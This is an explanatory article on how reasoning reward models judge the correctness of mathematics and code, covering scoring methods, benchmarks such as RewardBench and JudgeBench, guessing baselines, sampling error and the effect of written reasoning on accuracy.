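# How well reasoning reward models judge the correctness of mathematics and code

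## What is a reasoning reward model, and how does it judge a solution?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks the outputs of another model. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and to choose among the answers they produce. A reasoning reward model is a recent kind that writes out an analysis in ordinary language before giving its verdict. For a mathematics problem, it might check a proposed solution line by line, or solve the problem itself and compare the results.

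The solver is the model that wrote the solution, and a judge is any model that assesses it. A verifier is a judge that labels a single solution correct or incorrect, and a critic is a judge whose main output is a written account of the errors. One language model can do all of these jobs, including judging its own work. Researchers use these terms more loosely. For example, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats "verifier" as another word for reward model.

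### What reward models are for

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers many problems, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the reward model supplies the signal from which the language model learns. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from, so a judge is useful for training only where it gives the answers different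 rewards.

Reward models are also useful after training, in a procedure called best-of-N. The solver writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tried this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Using a reasoning verifier to choose among the solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, with no change to the solver. Reward models can also filter one model's solutions before they become training data for the next, as Liu and colleagues describe.

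### Scalar and generative reward models

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To build a scalar reward model, developers usually replace the final layer, which produces these probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on labeled solutions to give correct ones higher numbers than incorrect ones. The trained model takes in a problem and a solution and returns a number, such as 0.83, with no explanation. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) criticizes this design for spending nearly the same amount of computation on obvious cases as on hard ones.

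A generative reward model keeps the text-producing layer and gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares "answer-only" judges, whose entire verdict is the letter A or B, with "thinking" judges, which write a reasoning trace first. Only the thinking judges are reasoning reward models. To measure what the written reasoning contributes, an answer-only judge is a closer comparison than a scalar model, which also differs from a reasoning model in its output layer and usually in its training.

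### One judgment, from prompt to score

A judgment begins with a prompt, which contains instructions, the problem and the solution. *V1* (2026) includes a typical prompt for mathematics. The judge acts as a contest grader who must find the final answer and grade that alone, using the solver's reasoning only as evidence of whether the answer is trustworthy. The judge must write down the checks it performed and then, on a new line, give a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

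The meaning of a verdict depends on the criteria in the judge's prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) has a default prompt for comparing chatbot answers that lists helpfulness, relevance, depth and creativity alongside accuracy. A judge could follow this prompt faithfully and still prefer a detailed, well-written answer with a wrong result. The paper's prompt for mathematics and reasoning questions lists only correctness and helpfulness, and it includes an instruction to solve the question before comparing the answers.

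The judge then writes its analysis one token at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. The verdict comes last, so it depends on the analysis as well as the problem and the solution. The analysis can improve the verdict by identifying an error in the solution, but it can also make the verdict worse by introducing a mistake of its own.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solver overlooked the word "each", priced the pair at $8 and answered that Tim saves $42. The pair actually costs $16, so he saves $34. A scalar reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier recomputed the price of the pair, marked that step as incorrect and ended with "No", for a score of 0.0015. The researchers picked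 this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often a written check succeeds.

The last step is to turn the judge's text into a score. The judge may write a number, as under the *V1* prompt, where 10 means certainly correct, 5 uncertain and 1 certainly incorrect. It may instead write "Yes" or "No", which a program converts to 1 or 0. The program can also take the score from the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The verifier of Zhang and colleagues ends every analysis with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes" at that point. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the equivalent for comparing two responses, where the score is the log probability of the token that names the preferred one.

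When a reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, much of the detail that token probabilities could add to the verdict is lost. Once an analysis has concluded that a step is wrong, the token "No" is nearly certain to follow, however good or bad the analysis was. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same data, both from a small Llama model. The generative one was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when its token probabilities served as rewards in reinforcement learning. They give the near-certainty of the verdict token as one reason.

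One remedy is to sample several analyses of the same solution and average their scores. Zhang and colleagues normally used 32. In another of their examples, the solver had to rewrite the line x = 8 + 2t, y = −1 + 3t as y = mx + b, and it gave b as −23/2 instead of −13. The scalar model scored this solution at 0.827, while the reasoning verifier's average score was 0.438. That average would result if 14 of 32 analyses ended in a near-certain "Yes" and the other 18 in a near-certain "No". The average correctly favored "No", but if the analyses did split this way, any single one had a good chance of missing the error.

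### Judging one solution and comparing two

A judge that sees only one solution has to decide whether it is correct by an absolute standard. When a judge compares two solutions, it only has to decide which is better, and the point where they diverge often shows where to look for a mistake. Researchers usually build these pairs from one correct and one incorrect solution, as *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) does. With such a pair, a judge that is sure one solution is wrong can infer that the other is right.

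The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* writes its reasoning and then names the better of two responses, with no ties allowed. In practice, there is no guarantee that either response is correct. In one published transcript, the judge writes that neither of two programs solves the problem as required, then picks one because its instructions require a choice. A judge can therefore prefer a wrong solution even when its comparison is sound.

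When a model compares two answers, their order can also affect its verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, and in most of the others it favoured whichever answer came first. Raychev and colleagues therefore run each comparison in both orders and discard the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, so pairwise verdicts have to be converted into scores. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Wang and colleagues count how many other answers in the group each answer beats. For best-of-N, a knockout tournament is enough. With eight candidates, it takes seven judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28.

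A more accurate judge does not necessarily train better models. In experiments on creative writing by Raychev and colleagues, thinking judges agreed with a reference evaluator more often than answer-only judges did, but models trained with the answer-only judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. The result may not carry over to mathematics, because stories have no correct answer and the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. It is still a reason to measure a judge's accuracy separately from its value in training.

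### Why mathematics and code

A judge's accuracy is easier to measure on mathematics and code than on stories or advice, where the only standard is human opinion and people disagree. Many mathematics problems come with an answer key, and programming tasks can come with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Researchers can use these to label thousands of solutions correct or incorrect, then count how often a judge's verdict matches the label.

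The same tools often make a judge unnecessary. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes training without a reward model. A program extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with the answer key, and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Where a reliable key exists, a judge of final answers would probably add little.

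A judge is needed when there is no answer key or test to check a solution against. Liu and colleagues mention new questions, and fields in which correct answers are unavailable or expensive to obtain. Someone who asks a coding assistant for a new function has rarely written tests for it. A mathematical proof can't be checked by matching a final answer, because the whole argument has to hold. For that reason, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find faults in written proofs and used it to train the model that writes them. That model achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Reward Reasoning Model* used its judge similarly, to supply the rewards for training another model on general questions without reference answers. That model's scores on two standard tests rose steadily.

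Researchers test judges on problems with known answers to learn how they would perform on problems whose answers nobody knows, which leaves a gap in the evidence.

### A worked example: the area of a triangle

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to test chatbots. One question asks for the area of a triangle with vertices at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). A standard formula gives half the absolute value of a sum of three products:

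½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |0 − 3 − 3| = 3

Another method gives the same result. The two sides that meet at the origin are perpendicular, with lengths √2 and 3√2, so the area is half their product, which is 3.

For questions of this type, MT-Bench gives the judge a reference answer, which is a solution to compare against. GPT-4 wrote the reference answer for the triangle question, which Krumdick and colleagues reprint. GPT-4 set up the formula correctly but then wrote the middle product as +3 instead of −3. This makes the sum zero, so the reference answer is that the three points lie on one line and form no triangle.

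Suppose a judge receives two solutions, one with this faulty working and the answer 0, and one with correct working and the answer 3. Its rulings depend on how it evaluates them.

| What the judge does | Solution ending in 0 | Solution ending in 3 | Preferred of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each step correctly | Rejects | Accepts | 3 |
| Solves the problem again and gets 3 | Rejects | Accepts | 3 |
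| Solves the problem again, repeats the sign error and gets 0 | Accepts | Rejects | 0 |

A judge that checks steps can do so without working out its own answer to the problem. It multiplies −1 by 3, finds that the solution has +3 instead of −3, and can identify the faulty line. But if the solver had written only "0", there would be no steps to check. A judge that solves the problem again can check a bare answer. If it compares only the final answers, though, it can't locate the solver's mistake, and it would accept a solution that reached 3 through two errors that cancel.

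The judge that repeats the sign error gets both verdicts wrong, while guessing would get one right on average. Its analysis may read as smoothly as a correct one, and its probability of "Yes" for the wrong solution may be close to 1. Averaging over many analyses helps if the judge makes the error only occasionally, but not if it does so nearly every time.

A judge can misjudge a solution even when it can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers to a simple shopping sum, one of which gave the total as $295. In its analysis, GPT-4 correctly listed the amounts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When given only the question, it correctly answered $280. The wrong total had apparently come from the solution it was reviewing.

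A faulty reference answer can do the same damage. The MT-Bench prompt for graded comparison instructs the judge to first compare each answer with the reference, so a judge that follows it on the triangle question would favour 0 over 3 even if its own arithmetic were sound. Inflection AI stated in its product announcement *Inflection-2.5* (2024) that nearly 25% of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples in MT-Bench had incorrect reference solutions or flawed premises. Krumdick and colleagues later checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions by hand and found that 15 of the references were wrong or inconsistent.

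## How is a judge's accuracy on mathematics and code measured?

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that anyone can use to score and compare judges. Most items are response pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it prefers the correct solution.

Making good pairs is difficult. If the correct solutions also differ from the incorrect ones in length or layout, a judge can score well without checking any mathematics.

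### The pairs in RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which became the most widely used test of reward models. Its Reasoning section contains 984 pairs of programs and 447 pairs of mathematical solutions. The programs come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 short programming tasks in each of six languages, with a working program and a buggy one for every task. The two programs often differ by only a token or two, so the judge has little besides the bug to tell them apart.

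The mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to competition problems. The correct solution in each pair is the dataset's human-written reference answer, and the incorrect one comes from a version of GPT-4. The section score weights mathematics and code equally, which can hide a large gap between them. For example, GPT-4o's score of 84.9% is the average of about 97% on code and 72.5% on mathematics.

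The human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, suggests that this difference may partly explain why accuracy on these pairs has passed 95%. Some results from Lambert and colleagues are hard to explain otherwise. One reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters preferred the correct solution in 95.1% of the mathematics pairs, far more often than GPT-4o did. It is unlikely to be better at mathematics than GPT-4o, since it scored between 49% and 68% on code, depending on the language.

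Another small model was right on only 4.3% of the mathematics pairs. Guessing would give about 50%, and reversing this model's verdicts would give nearly 96%, so it must have responded to something that separates correct answers from incorrect ones almost perfectly, and preferred the incorrect ones. The code pairs have oddities too, since the same model was right on one of the 164 C++ pairs and all 164 Python pairs.

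Lambert and colleagues list misleading format cues in the Reasoning section as a possible limitation of their benchmark, RewardBench. *reWordBench* (2025) tests this directly by swapping the answer formats of the correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, one of 28 alterations to RewardBench items that should leave a good judge's ranking unchanged. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives the heading "# Answer" as an example of such a format. After the swap, rewards for the correct solutions fell sharply and rewards for the incorrect ones rose, although the mathematics had not changed.

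The best reward models eventually reached about 97% on the Reasoning section. With top scores this close to the ceiling, the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate good judges from each other. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) name contamination as the likely cause of the high scores, meaning that the training data included test material or something close to it. Developers often train reward models on PRM800K, and a model trained on it could also learn what its reference answers look like. Contamination and style may well both raise scores, and a high score alone can't show how much each contributed.

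### Controlling style and finding new questions

One remedy is to have a model write the correct solutions as well as the incorrect ones. RewardMATH, a benchmark that *AceMath* describes, replaces each human solution with a GPT-4 rewrite and presents it with nine incorrect solutions from various models. Most reward models pick the correct solution about 30% of the time or less. Accuracy is lower than on pairs partly because a random choice is right 10% of the time among ten solutions, compared with 50% between two.

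*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers checked its answers with answer keys and unit tests, then kept one of each kind. This produced 529 mathematics items and 228 code items.

They also varied the style of the answers. GPT-4o's original answers were long and used Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. GPT-4o rewrote each answer as plain text and as a short summary. In mathematics, the three versions average roughly 720, 500 and 320 tokens, and correct and incorrect solutions of the same style are almost equal in length.

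Each item has three versions of the correct solution and three of the incorrect one, which makes nine possible comparisons. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both solutions have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct solution is more elaborate, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect solution is more elaborate. A judge that always preferred the more elaborate solution, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. It would average 50% overall, the same as guessing every time.

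A leading scalar reward model of 2024 had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, averaged over mathematics, code, chat and safety. This is slightly below chance, but the model could still have had some ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, offset by a preference for elaborate answers.

RM-Bench still relies on published problems, which may have been in a judge's training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its questions from previously unreleased conversations between real people and chatbots. Its mathematics subset has 183 questions, which range from middle-school geometry and physics to college calculus, combinatorics and chemistry. It has no code subset. Each question comes with one correct and three incorrect solutions, so a random choice scores 25%.

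These questions had no answer key. Eight models each wrote five solutions per question, and the most common answer served as a provisional key. A small language model then graded the solutions against it. The provisional key would be wrong whenever most of the models made the same mistake, so the researchers also checked every item by hand. In one item, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The answer is acute and scalene in the correct solution, but obtuse in all three incorrect ones.

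Among the top-ranked judges in the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the mathematics subset, at 89.8%, and the best scalar reward model scored 77.6%. The researchers tried two prompts with each generative judge and reported the better result, which slightly favors those judges. One prompt had the judge pick the best of the four solutions, and the other had it rate each solution separately from 1 to 10. Separate ratings often produced ties, for which the judge received partial credit.

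Malik and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on the whole benchmark predicts how useful it is in practice. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated strongly (0.87) with results when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, very low scores tended to predict poor results, but reward models with middling scores often produced models as good as those trained with high-scoring ones.

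### JudgeBench: right and wrong answers from one solver

JudgeBench is based on the idea that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Tan and colleagues used this to find difficult pairs of right and wrong answers, taking questions from existing tests that come with a way to check answers. The mathematics questions are from LiveBench, which draws on competitions such as the AMC 12, an American high-school contest. The programming problems are from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces.

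GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program graded the answers. The researchers discarded every question that GPT-4o had always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. They then built pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the remaining questions.

The grading program sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format. In one multiple-choice question, GPT-4o had to repeat its chosen letter five times and wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII". A pair built on that answer would have contained two correct solutions. A model therefore also graded each answer to the mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge questions, and the researchers dropped any answer on which the program and the model disagreed.

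The result was 350 pairs, with 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on code. (An appendix to the paper gives 46 for mathematics, but only 56 fits the total.) Since GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, their style is similar, and a judge can infer almost nothing from length, as correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561.

This method removes every question that GPT-4o never answered correctly, so JudgeBench doesn't measure how judges perform on problems the solver can't solve. The pairs may also be unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge. To test this, the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64% on GPT-4o's pairs and 45% on its own. The other judges also did somewhat worse on Claude's pairs, so part of Claude's drop is explained by those pairs being harder in general.

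In both JudgeBench and RM-Bench, a mathematical solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so a judge that rejects such a solution because of a real gap in the argument is marked wrong. A program counts as correct if it passes its tests, even if it has a bug that they don't catch.

### What a guesser would score

JudgeBench shows each pair of solutions twice, in opposite orders, because many judges favor whichever answer comes first. A judge gets credit if it picks the correct solution both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and two ties count as wrong. This measure is order-swapped accuracy, and the score expected from guessing depends on how the guesser behaves.

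A judge that guesses at random each time has a ½ × ½ chance of being right in both orders, so its expected score is 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer is wrong in one of the two orders for every pair, so it scores 0%. If a guesser picks the first answer with probability q, its expected score is q × (1 − q), which is never more than 25%. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, behaved much like such a guesser when its prompt asked for a verdict without an explanation. It picked the first answer in 624 of 700 showings, or 89%. A guesser with that rate would be expected to score 9.7%, and Mistral scored 7.4%.

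Choosing "tie" at random some of the time raises a guesser's score slightly. A guesser that chooses "first", "second" and "tie" with equal probability makes two correct picks 1/9 of the time and one correct pick and a tie 2/9 of the time, for a total score of 33%. This is the highest expected score for guessing separately on each showing.

A guesser reaches 50% only if it picks the same solution when the order changes. For example, it could always pick the solution with more commas, assuming the number of commas is unrelated to correctness. Tan and colleagues mark 50% as the level of random guessing, which is correct for this kind of guesser but too high for one that flips a coin for each judgment.

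| Measure | Guesser | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| One of two solutions, shown once | Picks at random | 50% |
| One of four solutions | Picks at random | 25% |
| One of ten solutions | Picks at random | 10% |
| Order-swapped pair | Always picks the first | 0% |
| Order-swapped pair | Flips a new coin each time | 25% |
| Order-swapped pair | Keeps the same guess in both orders | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy (explained below) | Accepts any fixed share at random | 50% |

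A judge can therefore score below 50% on JudgeBench and still sometimes recognize correct solutions. Requiring a correct verdict in both orders also lowers scores above 50%. A 70-billion-parameter model from Skywork was right in both orders on 57.4% of pairs and gave contradictory verdicts on 18.3%. One of the two verdicts on each contradictory pair was correct, so counting every verdict separately would give the model 57.4 + 18.3/2 = 66.6%. Without ties, order-swapped accuracy equals ordinary accuracy minus half the rate of contradiction.

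JudgeBench penalizes a judge whose choice changes with the order of the solutions, which complicates comparisons between pairwise judges and scalar reward models. A scalar model always avoids this penalty because it scores each solution separately. If it beats a pairwise judge on JudgeBench, the reason may be partly that it is more consistent, rather than better at spotting errors.

### Judging one solution at a time

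Verifiers need a different measure because plain accuracy depends too much on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions. If 80 out of 100 solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 80% accurate without checking anything.

Researchers avoid this by using balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. The verifier that accepts everything has rates of 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Random guessing also gives 50%, whatever share of solutions it accepts. For example, a verifier that accepts 70% of all solutions at random has rates of 70% and 30%.

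Suppose a lenient verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions but rejects only 30% of incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy is 62.5% regardless of how many solutions in the test set are correct. Its plain accuracy depends on that share, and would be 88.5% if 90% of the solutions were correct but 43% if only 20% were. The two rates are worth reporting separately because a lenient verifier and an overly strict one can have the same balanced accuracy while making opposite mistakes.

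Balanced accuracy is also on the same scale as accuracy on pairs. Suppose the lenient verifier labels each solution in a pair separately, and we choose the one it accepts, or choose at random if both get the same label. Over random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, we would choose the correct one 62.5% of the time, which equals the verifier's balanced accuracy.

### Sampling error

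Even a well-designed test only estimates a judge's accuracy, because another set of similar problems would produce a different score. If the judge's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The score will be within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

For a judge that scores 80% on JudgeBench's 42 code pairs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/42), or 6.2 percentage points. The margin is about 12 points either way, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from about 68% to 92%. Each pair changes the score by 2.4 points. The next table gives the margin for each test at 80% accuracy, counting one verdict per item.

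| Test | Mathematics items | Margin (points) | Code items | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 447 | ±3.7 | 984 | ±2.5 |
| RM-Bench | 529 | ±3.4 | 228 | ±5.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 183 | ±5.8 | none | – |
| JudgeBench | 56 | ±10.5 | 42 | ±12.1 |

The formula fails at extreme scores. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, judged all 42 code pairs correctly, so the formula gives an error of zero. Yet a judge with a true accuracy of 92% would get a perfect score about 3% of the time. The code pairs left no room to measure improvement, at least for that model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* entry, which covers 19 judges, lists the whole benchmark as not saturated. CodeJudgeBench, a later test devoted to code, has many more items.

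The difference in accuracy between two judges on the same test depends only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose that, among the 42 code pairs, judge X is right on six that judge Y gets wrong, and Y is right on two that X gets wrong. X then leads by 9.5 percentage points, but two equally good judges would split those eight pairs at least this unevenly about 29% of the time.

Tan and colleagues tested whether their benchmark was large enough by expanding the general-knowledge set from 154 pairs to 770. The ranking of six judges stayed the same, although individual scores moved by up to 4.3 points. This suggests that broad rankings are reliable, but the mathematics and code sets are much smaller than the general-knowledge set.

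Larger tests can also be less precise than their size suggests, because their items are not all independent. RewardBench's 984 code pairs are the same 164 tasks in six languages, and a judge that misses a bug in Java may well miss it in C++. If its verdicts always matched across languages, the test would in effect have only 164 items, and the margin of error would be 6.1 points instead of 2.5. The problem is milder in RM-Bench, where 529 mathematics items come from 447 source problems, so some problems must appear more than once.

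## Does writing out reasoning before the verdict make it more accurate?

Writing out reasoning before the verdict usually makes general-purpose language models more accurate at judging mathematics and code when they are only prompted to judge, not trained to. The gain varies a lot, and much of it seems to come from the judge working out its own answer to the problem. A judge that already has a reliable answer to compare against gains less, and can even become less accurate.

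### GPT-4 and ten mathematics questions

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran an early test with GPT-4 as the judge. They used ten mathematics questions, each answered by two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, which made 20 judgments per prompt. The researchers counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed at grading 14 times out of 20. When a second prompt told it to answer the question itself before grading, it failed 6 times. A third prompt gave it an answer it had generated independently to use as a reference while grading, and it failed 3 times.

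Unlike the default prompt, the second prompt required GPT-4 to attempt the problem. GPT-4 normally explains its verdicts under the default prompt too, so this experiment doesn't compare verdicts with and without written reasoning.

Having GPT-4 solve the problem itself before grading didn't always help, because in many cases it made the same mistake as the answer it was about to grade, much as it did with the shopping sum described earlier. The third prompt avoids this problem because GPT-4 writes the reference before it sees anyone else's answer.

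There are too few judgments to show that the third prompt is better than the second. If all 20 judgments were independent, two equally good prompts would split nine failures 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 45% of the time. They would split 20 failures 14 to 6 or more unevenly only about 3% of the time, so there is better evidence that answering first helps. But each question appears twice, so both comparisons are less certain than these percentages suggest.

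### Answering first on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison on JudgeBench's harder pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge. With one prompt, GPT-4o only had to pick the better response. With the other, from the Arena-Hard project, it had to write its own answer, analyze both responses and then give a verdict. The researchers also used the Arena-Hard prompt with other models, including several trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a scalar reward model for comparison.

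| Judge | Before the verdict | Mathematics (56 pairs) | Code (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict-only prompt | No explanation required | 66.07% | 61.90% |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | Own answer, then analysis | 75.00% | 59.52% |
| o3-mini, low effort | The same, plus trained reasoning | 83.93% | 83.33% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | The same, plus trained reasoning | 85.71% | 92.86% |
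| o3-mini, high effort | The same, plus trained reasoning | 87.50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus trained reasoning | 80.36% | 92.86% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | Nothing | 83.93% | 50.00% |

Answering first raised GPT-4o's score on mathematics from 37 correct pairs to 42, or almost nine percentage points. Its score on code fell from 26 to 25, which is too small a change to mean much. The mathematics result isn't conclusive either. Even if the longer prompt gained five pairs and lost none, two equally good prompts would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. Over all four subjects, GPT-4o's score rose from 178 to 198 correct pairs out of 350.

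The two prompts also come from separate projects and word the task differently, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. JudgeBench requires the right verdict in both orders of the two responses, so a prompt can also raise the score by making the judge less sensitive to order, without making it better at finding errors.

### Models trained to reason

The models trained to reason did much better than GPT-4o, especially on code. Their written reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because these models are also better at solving mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it was judging its own answers.

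The three o3-mini scores make a fairer comparison because they come from the same model and prompt and differ only in the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. At high effort, it judged two more mathematics pairs and seven more code pairs correctly than at low effort. Its accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 70.57% to 80.86%. More reasoning helped, but the model reasons somewhat even at low effort, so these scores don't show how it would do with no reasoning.

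*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also narrows the comparison, by testing DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. When choosing among ten possible answers to a mathematics question, R1 was right 92% to 94% of the time and V3 56% to 60%. But a model can produce long reasoning without becoming a reliably better judge. A smaller reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's outputs, scored 37% in one experiment and 57% in another, against 43% and 41% for the ordinary Llama 3.3.

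Choosing among ten bare answers is very close to solving the problem, so R1's large lead may reflect its skill at mathematics more than its ability to check someone else's work. In the same experiments, inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made the reasoning models more likely to choose the later one, although the phrase adds no evidence.

### A judge that writes nothing

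A model can judge mathematics well without writing out its reasoning. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the scalar model in the table, got 47 of the 56 mathematics pairs right, the same number as o3-mini at low effort and five more than GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt.

This model was trained as a judge, unlike GPT-4o, and like any scalar model it avoids JudgeBench's penalty for contradictory verdicts. Even with these advantages, it would be hard to reach 84% without some ability to recognize correct mathematics. Crude style or length cues are unlikely to explain the result, since JudgeBench largely removes them.

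On code, the same model scored 50%, which is what a scalar model would get by guessing. Three of the four other scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested also scored 50%, and the fourth scored 54.76%. What these models learned from their training data helped them judge mathematics but helped little on competitive programming problems.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

A cleaner test keeps the model and prompt fixed and only switches reasoning on or off, which some recent models allow. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They showed the models each RewardBench pair of answers in both orders. On the Reasoning section, which combines mathematics and code, switching reasoning on raised each model's accuracy by 19 to 21 percentage points.

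The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 77.06% to 96.08%. RewardBench has the misleading style cues described earlier, but the cues were the same in both modes, so they don't easily explain the difference.

Part of the improvement was greater consistency. In a sample of pairs from RewardBench's Reasoning category, the same model kept its verdict when the two responses were swapped on 76% of pairs without reasoning and 96% with it. If the accuracy figures count every verdict separately and the sample is representative, reasoning also reduced the share of pairs that the model got wrong in both orders from about 11% to about 2%.

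Jayarao and colleagues also tried to improve the judges' accuracy while reasoning was switched off. Showing the largest model examples of correct judgments raised its accuracy to between 79% and 81%. Giving it grading criteria, or combining several of its verdicts, left its accuracy below 79%. A reference answer from the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped most, raising accuracy to 85.65%, still more than ten points below the result with reasoning. The smallest model gained nothing from the reference. For the largest model, reasoning used about 2.5 times as much computation as a plain verdict, while giving seven examples used almost nine times as much.

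*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) made the same kind of comparison on JudgeBench with much newer models. The judges could output only a verdict and a probability, so with reasoning off they couldn't work anything out in writing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, rose from 65.6% to 84.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored highest, at 94.7%. The paper also cites an earlier result of 93.1% for GPT-6.

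These scores aren't comparable with those of Tan and colleagues. Subramanian averages a judge's probabilities over the two orders of the solutions and counts the solution with the higher average as the judge's choice. A judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped can therefore still get the pair right, and guessing would score about 50%. The scores also combine all four JudgeBench subjects, and only 98 of the 350 pairs are mathematics or code.

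The comparison for the small Qwen model is rougher because its reasoning run used one order instead of two and was limited to 4,000 tokens. The limit forced the model to stop reasoning and answer in at least a quarter of its judgments, so it might have done better with more tokens. Even with this limit, a typical judgment took about two minutes on a laptop.

The next table compares results with and without written reasoning. The last column gives the fall in the error rate as a share of the original rate, because a good judge has fewer errors left to correct.

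| Judge | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench Reasoning | 51.5% | 70.3% | 39% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RewardBench Reasoning | 65.8% | 86.9% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | RewardBench Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% | 56% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by less than half as many percentage points as Qwen3.5-4B's, but it removed just over half of each model's errors. Among the Qwen3 models, it removed a larger share of the bigger models' errors. These five results don't suggest that reasoning helps better judges less, except that they have fewer errors to remove.

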